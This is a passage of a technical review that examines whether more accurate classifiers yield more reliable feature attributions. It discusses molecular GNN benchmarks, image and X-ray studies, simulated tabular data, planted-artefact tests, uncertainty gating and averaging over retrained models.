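PAINS structures already contain many carbon atoms, so the replacement leaves much of their shape intact. F1 falls less, perhaps because the network still detects what remains or because it uses features elsewhere in the molecule. For the ring tasks, a correct classifier's prediction should not change, since a ring of seven carbons is still a large ring.

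Some of the altered molecules are also chemically impossible. The phosphorus in a phosphate group forms five bonds, counting a double bond as two, but carbon can form only four, so it cannot replace the phosphorus. The classifier may change its answer only because such a molecule is unfamiliar.

The most informative test uses exact Shapley values computed from the labelling rule itself. The researchers treat a molecule's atoms as players in a game. To score a set of atoms, they delete the rest of the molecule and apply the rule to what remains, which gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Shapley values of this game are the correct attributions for the rule and don't depend on any trained network.

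If a molecule has one boron atom, that atom gets 1 and the others get 0. If it has two, either is enough for a "yes", so each gets ½. An indole needs all nine of its atoms, so each gets 1/9. Only the atoms in the pattern can affect the answer, so an exact calculation for an indole has to consider 2⁹ = 512 sets of atoms, rather than the more than 34 billion sets in a 35-atom molecule. Applied to whole molecules, the rule reproduced the published labels of all 50,000. The evaluation excludes ring counting because every ring matters, which makes the exact calculation too large for many molecules.

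The game also gives a measure of how complicated each task is. An interaction is the part of a result that appears only when several atoms are present together, and its order is the number of atoms involved. The highest order in a molecule has a median of 1 for the three atom tasks and 9 for indole, PAINS and large rings.

Explainers that report only the effects of single atoms and pairs misrepresent high-order interactions. In an indole, no pair of atoms has any effect without the other seven. An explainer limited to pairs still has to divide the credit among the 36 possible pairs, so it reports interactions that don't exist. GraphSHAP-IQ, an explainer designed to find interactions, avoids this only if it considers interactions of a high enough order, which quickly takes too much computation. It also replaces an atom's features with neutral values, whereas the rule's game deletes the atom,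 so even its exact results measure a slightly different effect.

### What exact attributions reveal about the network

Proszewska and colleagues then computed the exact Shapley values of the trained GIN, again by deleting atoms. Because the network may respond to any atom, they had to use small molecules, between 22 and 100 of them per task. These attributions contain no sampling error, so they describe exactly how GIN responds when atoms are deleted. The table gives the attributions' AUROC for identifying the relevant atoms.

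| Task | Molecules | GIN's F1, all test molecules | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halogens | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indole | 78 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| PAINS | 100 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Large rings | 22 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

On the first four tasks, GIN almost always responds most to the right atoms, so poor explainer scores there can't be blamed on the classifier. GNNExplainer and GraphMask, for example, average only 0.69 over these four tasks and ring counting, where GIN's F1 is 99.6.

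On PAINS, by contrast, the exact Shapley values for one molecule have an AUROC of 0.10, so GIN responds more to most of the irrelevant atoms than to the relevant ones. A perfect Shapley explainer would reproduce these values and score just as badly against the task ground truth. At least part of the poor performance on PAINS therefore comes from the network, which weakens the claim that the explainers alone cause it.

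The mean is stronger evidence than the worst case. An F1 of 0.93 allows about seven errors in 100 molecules, so GIN may have misclassified the molecule with an AUROC of 0.10. But such errors can't account for the whole shortfall in the mean, because even if seven molecules had an AUROC of 0, the other 93 would average only 0.83.

The best practical explainers, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation, have an AUROC of 0.79 on PAINS, about the same as exact Shapley values, so a better approximation of Shapley values might not raise the best score on this task. Sampled Shapley values reach only 0.64, which suggests that the approximation adds its own errors. Both comparisons are rough, because the exact values cover only small molecules and the sampling method may not remove atoms in the same way as the exact calculation.

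Deleting atoms is a third possible source of error, besides the network and the explainer. It leaves fragments that were not in GIN's training data, and GIN's responses to them may have little to do with how it classifies whole molecules. The boron results suggest this. For a molecule with one boron atom, the rule has a single interaction of size 1. GIN ranks the boron first every time, but the overall distance between its interactions and the rule's averages 2.07, so it must respond to many other combinations of atoms. On PAINS the distance is 3.41. A network can therefore classify nearly every complete molecule correctly without following the rule on fragments.

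Proszewska and colleagues' exact Shapley values allow a more direct comparison. Each explainer could be scored against GIN's own Shapley values, on the same molecules and with the same way of removing atoms, which would measure the explainer's error separately from the network's. A further test could then replace the irrelevant atoms with realistic alternatives and check whether GIN's prediction changes. This would show whether its odd predictions on PAINS extend beyond fragments.

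## How far accuracy predicts the quality of attributions

The molecular benchmark compared only six networks per task, too few to settle whether more accurate classifiers get better attributions. Other studies have found anything from a strong positive link to a slightly negative one. Much of this disagreement comes from the standard each study used to judge attributions. Accuracy tends to help when researchers score attributions against the task or expert opinion, but mostly doesn't when they score them against the classifier.

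### Expert annotations as the standard

Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, trained seven image networks on each of two datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird. The other has 534 photographs, some of which show the kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and experts marked the trees' pixels. The researchers applied four explainers to every network and used AUROC to measure how well the attributions ranked pixels inside the marked areas above those outside.

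The table shows the correlation between accuracy and average AUROC across the networks. The published figures cover all seven, and the middle column excludes AlexNet.

| Explainer | Birds, seven networks | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees, seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

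Jia and colleagues call the link strong, but their evidence comes from only seven networks. Only the correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval that excludes zero when calculated by the method used for the molecular correlations. In the bird data, the link depends almost entirely on AlexNet, which was 49.5% accurate and had the lowest AUROC with every explainer. The other six networks range from 61% to 77% accuracy and show no consistent trend. In the tree data, the most accurate network classified only six more of the 108 test images correctly than the least accurate one.

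They also tracked each network over 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and AUROC correlated positively in all 56 combinations of network, explainer and dataset, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.97. This fits the linear model, because training brings a network closer to the best one of its kind. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and successive rounds are not independent measurements.

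Using AUROC on a few validation images to help choose the best round of training raised test accuracy by less than one percentage point, even with the best weighting chosen in hindsight.

Scoring attributions against annotations of whole objects can also penalise correct ones. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak, and a faithful explainer gives importance only to the beak, which fills a tenth of the bird's bounding box. The other nine tenths tie with the background at zero, so AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

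In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) object that scores of this kind mainly measure the quality of the classifier. They trained a network to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays on which radiologists had marked the relevant areas. They then fine-tuned one copy to make its Grad-CAM maps fall inside the marked areas and another to make them fall outside.

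The table uses AUC to measure the classifier and hit rate to measure the attributions. AUC is the probability that an X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The hit rate is the share of X-rays whose most important pixel lies inside the marked area.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | Original | 0.84 | 11% |
| | Tuned towards the marked area | 0.84 | 58% |
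| | Tuned away from it | 0.83 | 3% |
| Widened centre of the chest | Original | 0.83 | 36% |
| | Tuned towards the marked area | 0.87 | 93% |
| | Tuned away from it | 0.87 | 0% |

Two networks with the same AUC of 0.87 have Grad-CAM hit rates of 93% and 0%, so a classifier's performance doesn't determine how its attributions score. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the network or the explainer is at fault. The fine-tuning rewarded the Grad-CAM maps directly, so it may have changed the maps without changing which parts of the X-ray the network relies on, in which case Grad-CAM would be misleading too.

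Further experiments by Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the explainer matters a good deal. They fine-tuned three types of network, applied four explainers, and measured what share of the top-ranked pixels lay in the marked area. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the two versions of one network differed by 24 percentage points, although their AUCs were 0.724 and 0.723. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, the difference never exceeded about one point. It is safer to conclude that these scores depend on both the classifier and the explainer.

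### A simulated rule as the standard

Simulated data avoid the problem of incomplete annotations. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024, since revised) examines whether researchers can use SHAP and LIME to learn about the world. In 42.5% of 181 business papers that used these methods, researchers treated the attributions as evidence about the data and not just about the model.

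The researchers simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 examples each, in which a known formula with very little noise determined the label. The datasets cover every combination of four properties at three levels each:

- 10, 20 or 30 features
- 0, 5 or 10 squared terms
- 0, 5 or 10 interactions between features
- a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between one pair of features.

The attributions were scored on direction alignment and strength alignment. Direction alignment measures whether a feature's attribution moves the same way as the true outcome when only that feature changes. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the feature importances the explainer gives for the classifier and those it gives for the true formula. Because the same explainer produces both sets of importances, strength alignment mainly measures how far the classifier departs from the formula.

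For the best classifier on each dataset, both explainers did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment each fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to guessing.

Wang and colleagues trained three XGBoost models per dataset in each of four accuracy bands, from 70–75% to 85–90%, by varying the amount of training data and the model settings. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 per band, or about 0.3 from the lowest band to the highest. The other scores depended less on accuracy. This is better evidence of accuracy's effect than a comparison of different networks or datasets, because the rule stays the same while accuracy changes.

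They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for attributions to match the data, but not sufficient. The experiment supports the claim that it is necessary only for classifiers that fit badly. The highest possible accuracy, by the formula for the linear model, is about 98% even on the simplest of these datasets, so a model with 70–75% accuracy had missed much of the rule. As in Liu and Udell's experiment on stability, accuracy always fell because the models were worse, not because the labels were unpredictable.

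When noise limits the accuracy a classifier can reach, good attributions don't require high accuracy, as with the linear model. Wang and colleagues' introductory example, about who downloads an app, comes close to this situation. Their classifier was only 72% accurate, which they trace largely to noise because similar models reached at least 98% when they reduced the noise.

There is strong evidence that high accuracy is not sufficient for reliable attributions. For each dataset, the researchers took the ten best models, whose test accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features with SHAP. A feature's rank typically varied across the ten models by about a tenth of the number of features. In one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

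Correlation between features lowered alignment more than squared terms or interactions did, although only one pair of features was ever correlated. At a correlation of 1, the two features are identical. Suppose their weights in the formula are 0.9 and −0.4. A classifier with weights of 0.5 and 0 makes exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data can reveal the true weights.

A third of the datasets contain such a duplicate, and misplacing a single pair of features can greatly lower the strength alignment. With ten features, swapping those ranked second and eighth lowers it from a perfect 1 to 0.56, close to the worst scores in the study. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the data can't distinguish a feature from its duplicate. Real datasets seldom contain exact duplicates, but they often contain many features that are nearly interchangeable.

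### Agreement between accurate models as a warning sign

An analyst with real data can't compute alignment, because the true formula is unknown. Wang and colleagues suggest checking instead whether several accurate models agree. They treated the same ten models as a sample of each dataset's Rashomon set and averaged the rank correlation between feature rankings over all 45 pairs of models. They also measured how often the models made the same predictions. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with alignment.

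| Explainer | What the models agree on | Direction alignment | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Attributions | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Attributions | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Agreement between attributions is a good guide to whether the importance ranking is right, but a poor guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Agreement between predictions is almost useless for judging the ranking.

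Low agreement can also result from too little data. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained the three best types of model for each of five public datasets on samples of increasing size. SHAP attributions from different models varied widely with fewer than 128 examples and gradually converged as the samples grew, which is consistent with estimation error.

High agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models can rely on the same shortcut. The simulated datasets contained no shortcuts, so the correlations of 0.79 and 0.70 don't reflect this risk. Even in the simulations, the check may miss some problems, since correlation between features reduced alignment the most but agreement only slightly.

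Averaging the attributions of the ten models is a less reliable remedy. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but the appendix reports that averaging made it significantly worse. Both report that averaging didn't eliminate the failures. Giving SHAP four times as many background examples made no significant difference, so noise in the explainer was probably not the main problem.

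### A planted feature as the standard

All these studies compare attributions with the outside world. To compare them with the classifier itself, a researcher needs to know which features it uses. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added an artefact such as a watermark, a blurred edge or a patch of noise to every image in one class. Only the artefact predicts the label, so a network that clearly beats 50% accuracy must use it. This largely answers the objection that a network may ignore a planted feature.

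Of 100 such networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A correct attribution for these 70 should place nearly all its importance in the area where the artefact can appear, but none of the five explainers did so consistently. SHAP came closest. When the area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the importance there, compared with the 40% that an even spread would have given.

The researchers then tracked the networks during training, expecting the share of importance assigned to the artefact to rise with accuracy. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. They describe the trend for other combinations of explainer and artefact as very mild or noisy, and conclude that the explainers failed to detect the networks' growing reliance on the artefact.

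The flat trends alone don't prove this, because a network could use only the correct area from early in training and gradually learn to use it better. Its correct share would then stay high while its accuracy rose. The low shares for networks with over 95% accuracy are stronger evidence, because those networks had little useful information outside the correct area.

Another of their experiments kept accuracy high and changed the correct attribution. Instead of assigning labels completely at random, they kept the original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. The higher r is, the more a network can learn from the bird itself. Treating the bird and the artefact as two players in a Shapley game, with accuracy as the payoff, they showed that the artefact's share for a perfect classifier should be at least

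1.5 − r

The watermark's correct share is 100% when r is 0.5, 70% when r is 0.8 and 50% when r is 1. All 120 networks in this experiment were over 95% accurate, so accuracy did not indicate which share was correct. SHAP's share for the watermark fell as r rose, as it should, but for other artefacts even SHAP did not show this pattern.

The gap between accuracy and attribution quality was even wider for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review. Many people read these weights as attributions. The network was over 97% accurate, and only the articles could have made it that accurate. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly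 more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Correlations that mix datasets

Tests with planted features give a clear answer, but they use unusual data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 ordinary datasets. They explained a few test examples per class with LIME, Kernel SHAP (the general-purpose version of SHAP) and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. They then grouped the results by the model's F1 in 5-point bands.

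The scores compare attributions with the model, not the task. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between features' attributions and the changes in the prediction when those features are replaced. Selectivity tracks the prediction as features are removed in order of importance, and a lower value means the ranking matches the model better. Average sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly, so a lower value means steadier attributions. The table gives the averages for Kernel SHAP on examples that all three models classified correctly.

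| F1 | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| 70–75 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| 90–95 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| 95–100 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.40 |

As F1 rises, Kernel SHAP looks less steady and, by one measure, less faithful, but by another measure it looks more faithful in the top band. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that when criteria rank the same explanations differently, the choice of criterion partly decides which explanation counts as faithful. Feature ablation's faithfulness estimate averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 in every band, but the estimate works by replacing features, so it favours an explainer that does the same.

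Pereira and colleagues found only a weak link between F1 and their scores for attributions. The scores also differed little between examples that all the models got right and examples that all got wrong. They suggest that the complexity of the model's decision boundary (the surface that separates its classes) matters more than its performance. This is plausible, but they measured the number of features, not the boundary itself. The number of features had a correlation of 0.71 with how widely an attribution spreads importance.

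Part of that correlation comes from measuring spread by entropy, which can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of features. The limit is 2.3 for ten features and 4.6 for a hundred. LIME and Kernel SHAP also used 200 samples per explanation whether a dataset had 4 features or 1,776, and 200 samples can't determine 1,776 coefficients. An explainer can therefore do worse on a dataset with many features even if the model's boundary is simple.

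Each band also mixes datasets, which can hide or reverse the effect of accuracy. The table shows made-up results for three classifiers on each of two datasets.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A: accuracy | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Dataset A: attribution score | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Dataset B: accuracy | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Dataset B: attribution score | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

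Accuracy and score have a correlation of 0.89 across all six results, but −1 within each dataset. The overall correlation is positive because dataset B is easier for both the classifiers and the explainer. Within either dataset, the more accurate classifiers might score lower because they use a suppressor variable. If every classifier scored 0.62 on A and 0.82 on B, accuracy would make no difference to the score within either dataset, yet the correlation across all six results would be 0.95.

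Pooling datasets can also turn a positive correlation negative, as it does in Jia and colleagues' results. For the backpropagation explainer, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.75 on the birds and 0.79 on the trees. Pooling the 14 results gives −0.29, because the networks were much more accurate on the trees but their attributions had a lower average AUROC there (0.56, against 0.64 on the birds). An evaluator who wants to know whether a better classifier would have better attributions needs the correlation within a dataset.

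### Accurate models of different types

Even within one dataset, models that make the same predictions can have very different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared four types of tree model with logistic regression. Average accuracy was between 81.8% and 82.7% for the tree models and 79.2% for logistic regression. The study measured the rank correlation between the models' SHAP attributions on only the test inputs for which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total.

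The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. Overall, 35% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5. In 77% of comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed, and these are the features people are most likely to read about.

In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression models predicted income from census data. For 200 people who got the same prediction from both models, XGBoost's attributions went mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's went to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

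The study concludes that the disagreement comes from the type of model, based partly on a control experiment. With the same training data, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. But a correlation of exactly 1 suggests that changing the seed had no effect, as happens when XGBoost doesn't sample its training data, so the control can't show how much disagreement retraining would normally cause. For neural networks, the average correlation was 0.55 between two networks and 0.51 between a network and a model of another type, so changing the type added little to the disagreement.

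The explainer may contribute as well. The study used an exact version of SHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so every comparison between the two types also compared two versions of SHAP. When it applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of comparison shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study attributes this to LIME approximating every model with a linear one, which hides some real differences. Both explanations are possible, and running Kernel SHAP on all the models would help distinguish them.

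Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the attributions is wrong about its own model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a way to check. If two models have different top features, each should respond more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. For example, if the top feature is marital status for XGBoost and education for logistic regression, changing marital status should affect XGBoost's prediction more than logistic regression's, and changing education should do the reverse. If this doesn't happen, at least one of the attributions is probably wrong.

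### What an evaluator can infer from accuracy

**Under the task standard,** accuracy is informative when the evaluator compares it with the accuracy ceiling. A useful measure for two equally common classes is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the classifier has achieved:

(accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%)

The table applies it to the linear model, with 5 relevant and 15 irrelevant features.

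| Noise (σ) | Examples | Accuracy | Ceiling | Share of possible improvement | Irrelevant share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 70% | 76.8% | 75% | nearly half |
| 4 | 500 | 57.0% | 58.7% | 80% | 46% |
| 1 | 500 | 76.2% | 76.8% | 98% | 18% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 58.5% | 58.7% | 98% | 18% |
| 1.54 | 10,000 | 70% | 70% | over 99% | 7% |

The share of possible improvement ranks all five models correctly by attribution quality, although accuracy alone doesn't. It works here because a linear model loses more of the available signal as it puts more weight on accidental patterns.

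The measure is hard to use when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 58.7%, an error of half a percentage point in accuracy changes the share by about 6 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 10,000 test examples, and the estimate of the ceiling has to be at least as precise.

A low share is a reason to distrust attributions as evidence about the task. A high share rules out large estimation errors in a model like this one, but not shortcuts, suppressors or interchangeable features.

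When attributions are judged against expert annotations, inferring their quality from accuracy also requires assuming that the experts marked the features an accurate classifier would need. This assumption is false if the experts draw a box around a whole bird but the beak is enough to identify the species.

**Under the model standard,** accuracy is almost no guide to whether an explainer is faithful, but it can help establish which features the model uses. If labels are random except for their link to a planted feature, a network that ignores the feature has only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 of 200 test images right. A network that reaches that score almost certainly uses the feature, in which case an explainer that gives the feature no importance is wrong.

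## What to do and report when the classifier is weak

If a classifier is weak because of estimation error, more data or better training will improve both its accuracy and its attributions. So it makes sense to try to fix the classifier before working on its explanations.

### Improving the classifier

In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) suggest testing whether more data would help by retraining the classifier on smaller and smaller subsets of the existing data. If accuracy hardly changes after small cuts and drops only after large ones, a shortage of examples probably isn't the problem.

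The change in accuracy can be easy to miss. In the linear model with σ = 4, cutting the training set from 500 examples to 250 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, while cutting it from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers it by about 0.1. Telling these drops apart takes a large test set and many repeated cuts. It helps to compare the feature rankings as well as the accuracy after each cut.

When accuracy stops rising, it may have reached its ceiling, or the model may be unable to express the rule. Training a more flexible model on the same data helps show which is true. If several very different models level off at the same accuracy, and an estimate of the ceiling from soft labels matches it, the ceiling is the more likely explanation.

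At the ceiling, neither a better model nor more data will raise accuracy, but more data can still make the attributions more stable, as it did in the linear model with σ = 4. Measuring new, informative features can raise the ceiling. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* can help locate the noise by explaining the model's estimated noise instead of its prediction. This could show, for example, that outcomes are harder to predict for certain age groups.

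### Setting a minimum accuracy

Some researchers refuse to interpret a model below a certain accuracy. A model that predicts poorly may have learned little about the world, and then its attributions can't reveal much either. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, list interpreting models that don't generalise well among the common mistakes. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which compares the feature rankings of five models, adds that interpreting a poorly performing model may have no practical value. Setting the minimum in advance also stops researchers from deciding that a model is good enough after seeing attributions they like.

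*Stratifying the Digital Divide* (2026), a study of internet performance, applies three rules of this kind. It interprets a feature only if

- the model explains at least 10% of the variance in the outcome
- shuffling the feature's values lowers the model's accuracy by more than 0.10
- this drop is at least 0.10 larger than the one in a null model, which serves as a random baseline.

Of two of the linear models, the first rule would pass the one with more weight on irrelevant features. The model with σ = 4 and 8,000 examples fails because it explains only 7% of the variance in new data, although just 18% of its weight is on irrelevant features. The model with σ = 1 and 47 examples passes because it explains about 21%, but nearly half of its weight is on irrelevant features. The null-model rule is safer because it compares each feature with chance.

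A fixed minimum accuracy also excludes whole fields. *ChaosMining* lists finance, medicine and scientific research as areas where signals are weak and the demand for explanations is high.

Lee and colleagues tested whether attributions from weak models are invalid. They simulated 10,000 examples with 20 independent features, whose weights were proportional to the numbers 1 to 20. They then weakened a random forest by removing either examples or features, starting with the most important features. Removing features leaves plenty of data but lowers the best achievable accuracy, because the missing features still affect the label. Comparing the two methods comes close to the comparison missing from the earlier stability studies, between a noisy task with many examples and a clean one with few.

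As the researchers removed training examples, the feature ranking changed slowly until the AUC fell to about 0.8, and then quickly. When they removed features instead, the ranking of the remaining ones was about as stable at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 as at higher values. A forest trained on all the features but only ten examples had an AUC of 0.68, and its importance values overlapped so much that the ranking meant little. A forest trained on all the examples but only ten features had a lower AUC, 0.62, but its importance values were clearly separated for most neighbours in the ranking.

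Results were less clear on six medical datasets with 198 to 1,569 patients each. Removing features left the rankings steadier than removing examples in three datasets and less steady in the other three, and only one difference in each direction was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues point out that real features are correlated, so removing one may change the correct ranking of the others. Once they had deleted the most correlated features, removing features was less harmful in 16 of 20 comparisons. That supports their explanation, but the datasets are small, and the reference rankings from the full data must be noisy too.

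The AUC of 0.8 shouldn't become a new minimum. The simulated labels contained no noise, so a forest that had every feature and still scored below 0.8 must have had a large estimation error. On a task where even the best possible classifier would have a low AUC, the same score could be excellent.

For anyone using attributions to learn about the task, it makes more sense to require only that the classifier be clearly better than guessing and that its accuracy be close to the estimated ceiling. These requirements don't apply to debugging, since developers often explain a weak classifier to find out why it is weak.

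### Withholding attributions for uncertain inputs

A classifier that is reliable overall can still have learned too little about some inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, and we can estimate it by retraining the model several times and measuring how much the predictions differ. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* found that disagreement among candidate models carries over to their attributions and sometimes makes the explanation of an input arbitrary. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes withholding the attribution when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training.

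*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne used four tabular datasets (wine quality, dry beans, rice and bacterial proteins) and photographs of tomato leaves. They trained logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and two kinds of boosted trees on the tabular data. They estimated a forest's uncertainty from the variance of its trees' predictions. For neural networks, they repeated each prediction 50 times with random units switched off. The boosted trees had no uncertainty estimate that took little compute, so they used the estimate from a random forest trained on the same data.

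They first added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs. Average uncertainty usually rose as the attributions moved away from their original rankings, and for the leaf photographs the rank correlation was −1. This is weak evidence that uncertainty can identify which particular inputs have unstable attributions, because more noise affects both quantities and would make them move together even if it couldn't.

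A second test addressed that question by dividing clean inputs into three groups based on uncertainty, then adding the same noise to each. On the wine, beans and rice datasets, SHAP rankings were most stable for the least uncertain inputs, slightly less stable for the middle group and much less stable for the most uncertain.

The researchers then measured the effect of withholding attributions. They called an attribution stable if its feature ranking had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking for the clean input. The table shows the results of withholding SHAP attributions for the more uncertain half of the inputs to a random forest. The share that was stable before withholding follows from the published precision and recall.

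| Dataset | Forest's F1 | Stable before withholding | Stable among those shown | Stable attributions still shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.810 | 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Beans | 0.925 | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 0.919 | 88% | 100% | 57% |

Withholding worked least well for wine, where the forest was weakest. More than a quarter of the attributions shown were still unstable, and withholding also removed 43% of the stable ones. Withholding only the most uncertain tenth raised the stable share from 64% to 65%. The researchers think this is because the wine ratings are subjective and therefore noisy, which makes the forest similarly uncertain about most wines. With LIME and a neural network, withholding half of the wine attributions lowered average stability from 0.75 to 0.73.

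Even the good results for beans and rice may somewhat overstate how well the filter works. The test pooled ten levels of added noise and measured uncertainty on the noisy inputs, so the filter could have succeeded partly by detecting which inputs had the most noise.

The study also tested whether attributions are less faithful for uncertain predictions. When the researchers replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with their median values, uncertain predictions changed much less than confident ones. But they measured the change in log-odds, which can drop further when a prediction starts out confident. Replacing random features in each group would show how much of the difference is due to SHAP's ranking.

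A test with added noise features comes closer to counting false positives. The researchers added columns of random numbers to each dataset, retrained the models and measured the share of total absolute SHAP attribution that fell on the new columns. They added one to ten random columns per original feature for random forests, and one to three for logistic regression. If attribution were spread evenly across all columns, the random ones would receive 50% of it at a ratio of one to one and 91% at ten to one.

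The paper compares 50 inputs with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random. The random columns' share was consistently smallest for the low-uncertainty inputs, substantially larger for the high-uncertainty inputs and in between for the randomly chosen inputs. The paper shows these shares in a chart but doesn't list the numbers.

This is evidence that false positives under the task ground truth are concentrated in uncertain inputs. They may not be SHAP's errors, because the retrained models may actually use the random columns. A larger share of accidental attributions also doesn't always mean more noise. In the linear model, when an input's relevant features are all close to average, their attributions are small, so the accidental attributions make up more of the total.

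Withholding can save a lot of computation. If an uncertainty estimate takes m runs of the model, an attribution takes d runs, and the evaluator withholds a fraction ν of the attributions, the cost relative to explaining everything is

m/d + (1 − ν)

If estimating uncertainty takes 50 classifier runs per input and LIME takes 5,000, withholding half of the explanations reduces the total to 51% of the runs needed to explain every input. The researchers also suggest using a faster explainer for certain inputs and a more thorough one for uncertain inputs. The more thorough explainer can reduce sampling noise, but it can't make up for training examples that the classifier lacks.

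*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the uncertainty of an attribution from the shape of the classifier's decision boundary. If the boundary near two patients is very irregular, they can have different top features despite similar measurements and the same diagnosis. The method measures distances along the boundary and reports more uncertainty where the boundary is more irregular, then adds the uncertainty from the explainer's random sampling. It needs only the deployed classifier, but it can't show how the attributions would change with new training data.

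No such filter will catch a shortcut that all the models have learned. A classifier trained on wolves in snow can label a husky in snow as a wolf with very high confidence, and its attributions can be very stable.

### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging attributions over several retrained models removes some of the noise, but how much depends on how similar the models' errors are. Suppose that M models each give an attribution with variance v, and that any two of these attributions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the M variances plus the covariances of all M(M − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to ρv. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

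[Mv + M(M − 1)ρv] / M² = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M

The second term shrinks as M grows, but the first doesn't. The table shows how much of one model's variance remains.

| Models averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 73% |
| 25 | 4% | 33% | 71% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 70% |

With ρ = 0.3, ten models leave 37% of the variance, and no number of models leaves less than 30%.

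Models trained on the same data with different seeds share whatever error comes from the data. In the earlier example of the word "free", the training data contributed 84% of the variance, so ρ is 0.84 and averaging over ten seeds would still leave 86% of the variance. Resampling the data doesn't necessarily solve this. For least squares, averaging over many bootstrap samples gives almost the same weights as fitting the original sample. Decision trees usually benefit more, because small changes in the data can change their splits.

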